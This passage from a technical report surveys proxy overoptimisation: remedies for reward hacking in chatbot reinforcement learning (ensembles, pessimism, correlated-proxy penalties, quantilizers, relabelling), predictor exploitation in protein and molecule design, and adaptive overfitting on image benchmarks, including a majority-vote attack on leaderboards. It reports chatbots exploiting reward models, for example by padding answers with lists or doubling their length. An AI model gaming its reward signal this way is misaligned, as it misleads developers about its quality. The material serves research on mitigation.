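The labels in these experiments came from a gold model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained language model would share many of its errors, so they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each language model.

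The 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. On summarising Reddit posts, for example, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. They also agreed less as reinforcement learning moved the chatbot away from its starting point. Similar test accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how reward models will behave once someone optimises against them.

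Ensembles were more useful when their reward models had been pretrained separately. With best-of-n on the summarising task, summaries chosen by the mean score of five such models beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five models with shared pretraining and averaged 85.3% for single models. In reinforcement learning, chatbots trained with a weaker KL penalty moved further from the starting policy. Beyond some distance, their scores from the larger model often fell if they had been trained against a single reward model or an ensemble with shared pretraining. With separately pretrained ensembles, the scores fell only when the members were of the smallest size.

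Even the separately pretrained models shared some weaknesses. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the chatbot's answers were lists. On the summarising task, summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but summaries less informative.

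Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble tend to give different scores in borderline cases but may make the same errors far from their training data. When they do, the variance of their scores is low where the scores are worst, so subtracting it does not help.

The arithmetic of averaging explains why adding members has limited value. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, the variance of the average error is

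shared variance + independent variance / number of models.

With half of the variance shared, five models reduce the total from 1 to 0.6, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the optimised policy. As the ensemble grows, the quality of its policy approaches that of a policy optimised for the models' average score, and the gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models. If that average score is wrong, adding models only makes the policy follow the wrong score more closely.

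Limited compute also restricts how diverse an ensemble can be. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers achieved about the same gold score as three complete models. This design makes ensembles practical with larger reward models. But the outputs share everything except their last layer, so they seem especially likely to share the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found. A test against a gold model would not necessarily reveal those errors.

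### Pessimism and coverage

Another approach is to work out how much a reward model's known average error could matter once the policy has changed. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure that error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between the proxy and the true score on the starting policy's outputs. They measure the change in policy by a coverage number, C, which is the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so C is much more sensitive than KL to outputs that used to be very rare.

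By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy's average proxy score differs from its average true score by at most ε√C. Subtracting ε√C from the average proxy score therefore gives a lower bound on the average true score. Pessimism means optimising a cautious estimate like this one instead of the proxy score.

For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the proxy can overstate average quality by at most 0.21 with 8 candidates. With 200 candidates the limit is 1.0, which is the full range of scores, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

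The actual error may be far smaller, but a low average error does not rule out the worst case. If the reward model is perfect on 99% of the starting policy's outputs and wrong by one point on the other 1%, ε is only 0.1, but a search can still choose almost entirely from that 1%.

Huang and colleagues prove that a better algorithm cannot entirely remove the problem. For any method that can only sample answers and score them, and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case where some policy with coverage number at most C outperforms the method by at least ε√C/4. With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, the gap is at least 0.25. A developer can reduce it only with a more accurate reward model or a starting policy that gives good answers more often.

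Best-of-n can match this limit if the developer picks the right n and none of the ideal policy's answers is too rare under the starting policy. If those answers are only common enough on average, best-of-n can do worse than the limit. In both cases, its guarantee gets worse once n is too large.

Their alternative, called InferenceTimePessimism, penalises the χ² divergence, which is simply C − 1. The policy that maximises the penalised score gives each answer a probability of

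(starting probability) × (score − c)/β,

or zero if the score is below c. Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and c makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's extra weight therefore grows in proportion to its score rather than exponentially. If c is 0, an answer that scores 1 gets twice the boost of one that scores 0.5. Under a KL penalty with λ = 0.1, it would get 148 times the boost.

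The algorithm approximates this distribution by drawing answers from the starting policy and accepting each with a probability that depends on its score. More draws improve the approximation but do not change the target, so extra computing power cannot increase overoptimisation without limit. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method did not fall.

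That stability depends on β. If the penalty is too weak, the method settles on a distribution that still exploits the reward model, and if it is too strong, the method barely improves on the starting policy. The guarantee also requires the reward model's error to be small on the starting policy's own outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the training comparisons generally come from some other model, in which case accuracy on those comparisons does not show that the error is small where the guarantee needs it to be.

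### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers often have no estimate of the average error and know only that a proxy tends to rise and fall with what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by calling a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do.

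They say reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. This is a stricter test than overoptimisation, because a chatbot's true reward can fall from its peak and still be higher than when optimisation began. Under an earlier definition, a proxy had to be impossible to hack, but only a multiple of the true reward meets that condition.

The correlation is enough to derive a penalty. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r × the true reward + √(1 − r²) × an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Moving to a new policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². If the proxy's average rises by g, the true reward must therefore rise by at least

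(g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, where χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. An occupancy measure records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares only the policies' actions. A policy that turns a car's wheel slightly at one moment acts almost like the base policy, but the car may end up somewhere very different. In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in chatbot training, penalising differences in occupancy produced higher true reward than penalising differences in actions.

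Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train against every reward function with the assumed correlation to the proxy. For each policy they find the function that makes it look worst, and then choose the policy whose worst case is best. This max-min problem has an exact inner solution. The smallest possible rise in true reward is

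r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

With r = 0.6, g = 1 and χ² = 1.25, this guarantees a rise of at least 0.20 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.18 from the earlier bound. With χ² = 2, the new bound falls to −0.20, so the same proxy gain could come with real harm because the policy has moved further to get it.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods in five settings. The table gives the average true reward, and higher numbers are better.

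| Setting | Base policy | χ² penalty | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Max-min beat the base policy in all five settings, while the χ² penalty failed to prevent reward hacking in the pandemic simulation. But the χ² penalty gave a higher true reward than max-min in three of the settings. The comparison somewhat favours the χ² penalty, because its developers used the true reward to choose its strength, which nobody could do in practice. In the chatbot setting, an ensemble scored 16.12, lower than both methods.

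The measured improvements are real, but the theoretical guarantee did not certify any of them. The base policy has a worst-case reward of 0 by construction, so a perfect optimiser would never finish below 0, since it could keep the base policy. In the four simulations, the max-min policies had worst-case rewards between −1.4 and −268, which were generally much better than the χ² penalty's. One likely reason they fell below 0 is that a separate network has to estimate how often each policy reaches each situation, and Liu and colleagues found that this network was sometimes poor at recognising rare ones.

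The choice of r also matters a great deal, because a poor one may leave the policy worse than it was before optimisation. On the tomato task, where the base policy's true reward was 5.96, max-min achieved at least 6.65 with r between 0.2 and 0.6, but at most 1.02 with r at 0.1 or at 0.7 and above. On the traffic task, only two of the nine values tried, 0.3 and 0.4, beat the base policy. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample with known true rewards, or starting from a moderate value.

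### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is a much simpler rule that limits harm without any estimate of the proxy's accuracy. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions careful people would take, instead of taking the highest-scoring option.

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so if harm is never negative, expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline. Suppose one action in 1,000 from the trusted distribution does one unit of harm and the rest do none, so the baseline is 0.001. With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. It reaches that bound if the proxy ranks every harmful action in the top 1%, where they make up a tenth of the options, while a maximiser could choose a harmful action every time.

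The job interview example at the start of the report shows how much true value this caution gives up. If the employer acts as a quantilizer and hires at random from the top-scoring 1% of an unlimited pool, the expected true value is 1.88 with normal errors and about 1.22 with heavy-tailed ones. Hiring the top scorer among a million gives 3.44 with normal errors and 0.06 with heavy-tailed ones. The quantilizer therefore loses nearly half of the possible gain when errors are normal, but keeps most of its own gain when they are heavy-tailed.

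Its weakness is the factor 1/q. If the baseline harm is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the bound at q = 0.01 rises to 1, which allows a harmful action every time. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee, because a system that makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 1%, can make a particular sequence 100¹⁰ times more likely than the trusted distribution would. If harm comes only from certain sequences, a bound on each choice gives almost no protection. Taylor's rule therefore suits occasional decisions where the baseline is already very safe.

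### New labels for the optimised policy

The remaining approach is to keep optimising but retrain the reward model on new comparisons as the chatbot changes. If the old model rewarded pointless lists, for example, the new comparisons will include many such lists, which people can mark down.

Coverage shows why this can work. Suppose again that ε is 0.1. Choosing from the top 1% of answers in one step gives C = 100, so the proxy can overstate average quality by as much as 1.0. The developer could instead choose from the top 10%, collect labels and retrain the reward model until its error on those outputs is also 0.1, and then take the top 10% of them. This still leaves 1% of the original answers, but the second step has C = 10, which limits its overstatement to 0.32.

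*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a large-scale effort at Anthropic to update reward models and chatbots about once a week with fresh human feedback. The researchers reported that this improved both the data and the chatbots. They also trained two reward models on separate halves of a dataset, optimised a chatbot against one and used the other as a check. As Eisenstein and colleagues recount, both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the chatbot moved further from its starting point. The two reward models shared their pretraining, so the true gap may have been larger.

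These results support relabelling, but they do not show that it can keep working indefinitely. Wang and colleagues warn that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. New comparisons correct only the errors that judges notice. If people consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn that preference more accurately with each round.

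### What each method has to assume

| Method | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | Someone can measure true quality often and accurately enough to find the peak |
| KL penalty | Very large errors are rare enough near the starting policy, and high scores there do not favour worse answers |
| Ensemble | The reward models make different mistakes, even far from their training data |
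| Pessimism | The average error on the starting policy's outputs is small, and good answers are not too rare there |
| Correlated proxies | The designer roughly knows the correlation, and can estimate how far the policy has moved |
| Quantilizer | The trusted distribution is safe enough that 1/q times its harm is acceptable |
| New labels | Judges can recognise the errors that the policy has learned to exploit |

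The quantilizer needs the least information about the proxy, since its bound holds however inaccurate the scores are, but it limits the search just as much when they are accurate. Penalties, ensembles and pessimism permit more improvement but depend on quantities that developers usually have to estimate or guess.

Only early stopping and relabelling bring in new evidence about the true objective during optimisation, so they protect best against errors nobody anticipated, provided the judges can see those errors. The other methods can reduce the number of new judgements a developer needs, as the small KL penalty did when Coste and colleagues combined it with an ensemble, but the developer still needs some to check whether the chosen settings work.

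## Designing proteins and molecules against a learned predictor

A chatbot developer can collect new comparisons and retrain a reward model that has become unreliable, but a biologist designing a protein may not be able to do the same, because each new measurement requires making and testing a protein. Offline model-based optimisation uses no new measurements. The aim is to start from a fixed table of designs and their measured properties and propose a design better than any in the table. The designs may be proteins, DNA sequences, superconductors or the bodies of simulated robots.

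The usual approach is to fit a predictor, often a neural network, to the table and then search for the design with the highest predicted value. The prediction is a proxy for the property, which is the true objective.

A learned predictor can help find a design better than any in its dataset, without new data, because good features from different designs can be combined. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, give the example of a property that is a sum of contributions from separate parts of the design. If one known design has the best first half and another has the best second half, a predictor that has learned both contributions can identify the combination, even though nobody has made it yet.

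### Why the search leaves the data

Suppose a design is a single number x and its true property is 6x − x², which peaks at 9 when x = 3. The table covers designs spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the best of them scores 8. The best straight-line fit to these measurements is 0.67 + 4x, which explains 98% of the variation in the table, with a typical error of 0.3.

The search starts from the best known design. Gradient ascent then repeatedly moves the design in the direction that raises the prediction, by a distance proportional to the slope. The line's slope is 4 everywhere, so with a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.4 to x.

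| Steps | x | Predicted property | True property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.67 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 11.87 | 8.96 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 16.67 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 24.67 | 0.00 |

The first steps improve the true property. It then falls while the prediction keeps rising by 1.6 per step, and there are no measurements beyond x = 2 to show the difference.

A neural network can fit curves that a linear model cannot, but the training data do not determine its predictions outside the range they cover either. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, trained a small network on half of a one-dimensional range. Its predictions kept rising in the other half, where the true property dropped to zero.

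The problem is worse in real designs, which have many more dimensions. In one standard task, a superconductor is represented by 86 numbers. Suppose only one of them affects the property, with a slope of 1, and the fitted model has a false slope of 0.2, positive or negative, in each of the other 85. The predicted gain from a small step along the model's gradient is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes, which is 1 + 85 × 0.04 = 4.4. Only 1 of that 4.4 is real, so 77% of the predicted improvement is false even though each false slope is small.

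As with reward models, optimisation can fail even when the predictor is accurate on average. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that some functions are easy to predict on average and easy to optimise with full access, but impossible to optimise from a table of samples of reasonable size. One proof concerns a class of bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. No method that sees only the table can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, unless the table grows faster than any polynomial in the number of dimensions. The samples are enough to predict almost every value, but they do not reveal the few features that determine where the minimum lies.

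Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several standard search methods, a predictor only has to be accurate at the points the search visits. This is a much weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere. But once the search visits points outside the table, we can't use the table to check whether the predictor meets this requirement.

### Control predictors for molecule generators

Chemists use molecule generators, programs that propose new molecules with a high predicted score. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) looked for ways these programs go wrong. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe and repeat one of their tests, which needs no laboratory, in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

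The test splits a table of molecules into two halves with the same share of active ones, meaning molecules that act on a chosen drug target. It then uses three predictors of the same type:

- The optimised predictor learns from the first half and guides the search.
- The model control learns from the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control learns from the second half.

Renz and colleagues ran three generators against three drug targets, tracking the score being optimised and two control scores that the search did not optimise. A molecule that is really active should tend to score well on all three. The optimised score kept climbing, while the control scores were lower on average and sometimes fell during the search. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one predictor and its data, and advised stopping when the control scores stop rising.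 However, training a control on separate data leaves fewer molecules for training the predictor that guides the search.

Langevin and colleagues dispute the explanation. They found that the predictors already disagreed about ordinary molecules that no generator had produced. For one target, those with the highest optimised scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2. A search that simply found more molecules like these would produce the same gap. The dataset for that target had 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so each half contained about 20 of the active molecules.

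They then built two tasks on which the predictors agreed from the start, and the gap largely disappeared. They also started the generators from molecules similar to the predictors' training data, which Renz and colleagues had not done, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

They blame the predictor rather than the generator, but that does not make a high score more trustworthy. Choosing molecules by one noisy predictor selects for that predictor's errors, as in the job interview example, and a second predictor with different errors will score the chosen molecules lower. It is therefore useful to check how well independent predictors agree on high-scoring molecules before starting a search.

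Agreement does not guarantee useful molecules either. Even on the two new tasks, one generator produced molecules that no medicinal chemist would want, with repeated tetrazole rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. The predictors had seen no examples showing that such molecules are useless.

### Keeping proposals near known designs

One family of remedies restricts the search to designs that resemble those in the table. Conditioning by adaptive sampling, the method of Brookes and colleagues, first trains a generative model on the known designs, which gives each possible design x a probability p(x). It then aims to draw designs with a probability proportional to

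p(x) × probability that the property of x exceeds a target,

where the second factor comes from the predictor. Suppose p(x) is one in a million for a strange design and one in a thousand for a more ordinary one. If the predictor gives the strange design a 99% chance of exceeding the target and the ordinary one 20%, the method still favours the ordinary one by about 200 to 1.

Designs that exceed an ambitious target are too rare to find by sampling from p, so the method approaches the target in stages. It keeps a second generative model, q, which starts as a copy of p. Each round draws designs from q, sets a threshold near the top of their predicted values, and refits q to the same designs with weights of

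p(x)/q(x) × probability of exceeding the threshold.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) keeps the search close to the data. As q shifts towards designs that are rare under p, the ratio for those designs shrinks, and they have less influence on the search.

Brookes and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of green fluorescent protein, a glowing protein that biologists use as a marker. They fitted one model to real measurements and treated its output as the true brightness. They trained separate predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth. Three methods that ignored p moved to sequences with high predicted brightness but low true brightness. Of the eight methods tested, adaptive sampling found the brightest sequences.

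Staying near the data may also exclude the best design, which could be unlike anything in it. Brookes and Listgarten had raised this objection themselves a year earlier in *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018), arguing that a fixed model of known designs may restrict the search unnecessarily. Their earlier method, which had no such restriction, was one of the three that failed in the fluorescence simulation.

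### Scoring unfamiliar designs low

The other family leaves the search alone and changes the predictor. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train it to give low scores to the designs that gradient ascent would otherwise find. This is a form of pessimism, like the cautious scoring of chatbot answers. The loss is

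½ × average of (prediction − measurement)² + α × (average prediction at the end points − average prediction in the table).

Each end point is the design reached after 50 steps of gradient ascent from a known design. Training recomputes the end points as the predictor changes. The first term of the training loss is an ordinary fit to the data. The second term lowers predictions at the end points and raises them on the known designs, so that the predictor doesn't score everything low. The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

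In the one-dimensional example, with ten steps of size 0.1, this loss reduces the line's slope from 4 to 4/(1 + 3α). The choice of α then decides where the search ends:

| α | Slope | Final x | Predicted property | True property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 24.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.08 | 5.08 | 17.21 | 4.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 6.67 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 4.81 | 8.24 |

With α = 1, the search happens to stop at the best possible design, and the predictor underestimates that design's true value. With a smaller α, the predictor still overestimates the design it finds, and with a larger one, the search barely moves. The designer sees only the first four columns, and can't tell from them which α is best.

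Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues therefore set α automatically. They limit how far the average prediction at the end points may exceed the average in the table, using one limit for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones. They prove that, with a large enough α, the average prediction at the end points is no higher than the average true value. The proof assumes that the true property changes smoothly, which is doubtful for some designs. In one robot task, slightly changing a leg's angle can ruin the robot's performance. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so predictions for individual designs may still be too high.

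### Results on Design-Bench

Design-Bench is a set of eight design tasks for comparing such methods. Each method receives a dataset and submits 128 designs, and its score is the true value of the best one, averaged over eight runs. The table below gives results from Trabucco, Geng and colleagues for four of the ten methods they tested. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row. CMA-ES is an older general-purpose method that samples designs from a bell curve and shifts the curve towards the designs with the highest predictions.

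| Task | Best known design | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES | Adaptive sampling | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.973 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.651 | 0.730 |
| Drug molecule | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.085 | 0.473 | 0.633 |
| Neural network layout | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.985 | 0.683 | 0.459 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.439 |
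| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 1.214 | 0.876 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.724 | 0.892 | 0.949 |
| Hopper controller | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.604 | 0.141 | 2.056 |

The conservative model beat the best known design on all eight tasks, while adaptive sampling did so on six and plain gradient ascent on four. Caution did not always help, since plain gradient ascent had the best superconductor score of all ten methods. On the ant robot, though, plain gradient ascent did much worse than the best known design. Adaptive sampling failed on the hopper controller, where a design consists of 5,126 network weights and there are only 3,200 examples, probably too few to train a good generative model.

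These scores make every method look better than it is. Someone with 128 proposals can find the best one only by measuring them all, so the benchmark implicitly allows 128 new measurements at the end. The best proposal's score is also a poor guide to the typical proposal.

### When another learned model keeps the score

Six of the eight tasks have exact scores, from simulations, complete tables of laboratory measurements or, for the network layouts, training runs. For the drug molecules and superconductors, the "true" value comes from another learned model. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be inaccurate, but accept this because laboratory tests would make the benchmark impractical. The superconductor model ranks held-out materials well, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but a search may propose materials quite different from those.

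An earlier version of the benchmark had two more tasks with learned scorers, one for green fluorescent protein and one for a stretch of DNA called UTR that affects how much protein a cell makes. In *Overconfident Oracles*, Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) retrained the scorers with five random seeds and ranked 12 design methods under each. On the fluorescent protein task, three different methods came first depending on the seed. When they changed the scorer's architecture instead, one method moved from last place to second.

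The protein rankings may be so unstable because the methods' scores are so close. In the 2021 results for the conservative model, eight of the ten methods compared scored 0.864 or 0.865, so a tiny change in the scorer could reorder them.

The DNA rankings were more stable, with BootGen first under all five seeds. But fewer than 30% of its sequences passed basic checks of biological plausibility, such as limits on long runs of one letter. Five lower-ranked methods had pass rates above 90%. The scorer gave 0.78 to a sequence of all As and 0.86 to one of all Ts, both above the highest measured value in its data, 0.73. Stable rankings can therefore reflect an error that every version of the scorer shares.

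The same caution applies to more recent rankings on Design-Bench. In 2026, Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five of its tasks, and their method had the best average rank, 3.1. This is good evidence of progress on the tasks that are scored exactly, but weaker evidence of progress on those scored by a learned model.

### Results from the laboratory

Measurements of real proteins show that predictors get worse further from their training data. One of the fluorescent-protein scorers that Surana and colleagues examined was trained on variants with up to three mutations. It was reasonably accurate on those but poor on measured variants with 4 to 15 mutations. The protein has 237 positions, so even 15 mutations leave more than 90% of it unchanged.

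Designs close to a known protein can succeed fairly often. In *Design of cross-reactive antigens with machine learning and high-throughput experimental evaluation* (2025), researchers altered selected positions of a bacterial protein so that two different antibodies would bind to it. Of the 102 designs they chose, bacteria produced 83 in usable amounts, and 40 (39%) bound measurably to both antibodies.

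Another 2025 study, *Engineering Dehalogenase Enzymes Using Variational Autoencoder-Generated Latent Spaces and Microfluidics*, tested enzyme designs from a generative model in three rounds. An enzyme must dissolve properly to be useful, and the share of designs that did rose from 11% to 67% and then 75%. Six of the nine soluble enzymes were active. The numbers are small, and the rise could be due either to lessons from the earlier rounds or to easier designs in the later ones.

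These rates do not form a single curve of success against distance, because binding to two antibodies and dissolving in water are very different tests. A design can also fail before anyone can measure the property the predictor scores, as 19 of the 102 antigen designs did at production.

### What a new measurement adds

Suppose a second property equals 6x − x² up to x = 2 but then keeps rising with a slope of 2. Its measurements between 0 and 2 are identical to those in the earlier example, so any offline method will propose the same design for both properties. The conservative model with α = 1 proposes x = 3. This is the best design for the first property, but it scores only 10 on the second, where x = 6 would score 16. Choosing a penalty amounts to guessing which property is the real one, and a better penalty cannot extract information that the table does not contain. A single measurement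 at x = 4 would tell the two apart, because it would give 8 for the first property and 12 for the second.

A search that can't make new measurements should avoid designs with uncertain predictions, but one with access to a laboratory may have reason to test them, since even a failed design improves the predictor. *Cell-Free Protein Synthesis as a Method to Rapidly Screen Machine Learning-Generated Protease Variants* (2025) describes a search of this kind for better protein-cutting enzymes. The researchers trained an ensemble of networks on their own measurements and chose new variants partly for high predicted performance and partly for high uncertainty. They tested 10 variants of one region of the enzyme and 32 of another, and both average and best performance improved.

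Retesting existing designs can also change what researchers believe about them. When the antigen team retested their starting protein with an improved method, they found that it bound one of the antibodies weakly, which they had not expected, so they changed the project's goal. They could not have learned this by penalising unfamiliar designs, because the starting protein was the design they knew best.

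## Image benchmarks reused for years

The test set of an image benchmark is a more reliable proxy than a learned predictor, which can be wrong by almost any amount on a design unlike its training data. CIFAR-10 scores a program by the share of 10,000 small photographs it sorts correctly into ten classes, and ImageNet does the same with larger photographs and 1,000 classes. If the true objective is accuracy on all photographs of the same kind, the score's only error comes from which photographs happened to be in the test set.

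The textbook rule is to use a test set once, after making every other decision. But researchers compared new models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for about a decade, kept the ideas that raised the score and built the next models on them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists Goodhart's law among critics' objections to this kind of competition. The specific danger is adaptive overfitting, where a score is inflated because researchers chose models based on earlier results on the same test set. In theory the inflation can be large enough to make scores worthless, but on these two benchmarks it seems to have been small.

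### How much repeated testing can inflate a score

Suppose a researcher fixes k models before looking at any test result, and the test set has n images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance that one model's score is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

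ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

With 1,000 models and 10,000 images, ε is 0.023, so with 95% probability every model's score is within 2.3 percentage points of its true accuracy. A million models would raise the limit only to 3.0 points, because it grows like √(log k / n) for k models and n images.

This calculation fails once the researcher uses earlier scores to choose the next model, because that model then depends on the test set. The study of this problem is called adaptive data analysis. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) notes that the problem also affects scientists who let one result decide which test to run next, a habit that the statisticians Gelman and Loken call the "garden of forking paths".

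Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how bad the inflation can get. They describe an attack on a competition with yes-or-no questions, for which the attacker needs no data and no skill:

1. Submit k lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

With 10,000 questions, a random list's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the kept lists average about 50.4%. Each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given question, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With k = 1,000, about 500 lists vote, and the result scores about 57.1%. On new questions, the majority vote would still be right only half the time.

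The table compares this inflation with the limit for models fixed in advance, both in percentage points for n = 10,000.

| Submissions (k) | Largest likely error, models fixed in advance | Inflation from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 21.4 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 | 46.3 |

When k is well below n, the inflation is about 0.23 × √(k/n), so making 100 times as many submissions increases the inflation tenfold.

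Blum and Hardt tried the attack on the scoring system of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. They used 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The public score rose well above chance, but the final list of guesses got only about half of the other 8,000 labels right. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places. To offer any protection, rounding would have to be coarser than about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels behind the public score. Here that is about 1.6 percentage points.

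### A leaderboard that reports only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what competitors can learn from each submission. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise it repeats the previous best. If the best score so far is 80% and the margin is one point, a submission that scores 80.6% gets back 80%, as would a much worse one. A submission that scores 81.3% gets back 81%, because the Ladder rounds new scores to the nearest point.

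With a one-point margin, the reported score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This limits the number of different feedback histories a competitor could see. Each history determines a given competitor's next model, so all the models the competitor might ever submit form a list that does not depend on the test set. The list is very long, but the formula for models fixed in advance applies to it, and that formula depends on the list's length only through its logarithm.

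With the best choice of margin, the worst-case error is of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 1,000 submissions (k) and 10,000 questions (n), this is 0.12 before multiplying by an unknown constant, so the guarantee is weak for a test set of ordinary size. The Ladder did much better than that against the majority-vote attack. Most random lists do not beat the best earlier score, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. Among 1,000 random scores, only seven or eight on average are higher than all the earlier ones, so the attacker has very few useful lists to combine by majority vote.

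Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, using a version that sets its margin automatically. The ranking hardly changed, so honest competitors would have lost little. The protection weakens if one person holds several accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

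CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had no such rule, but Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow it unintentionally if they pay attention only to models that clearly beat the previous record.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Testing old models on new images is the direct way to look for adaptive overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), the first report on the project, explains that the finer labels in Tiny Images helped match the mix of images within each class. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr and paid online workers to check which class each belonged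 to, as ImageNet's creators had done.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking barely changed. The table gives accuracies for some of the models, in per cent. The last column is calculated from them and is explained below.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points | Drop in standard deviations |
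|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 |

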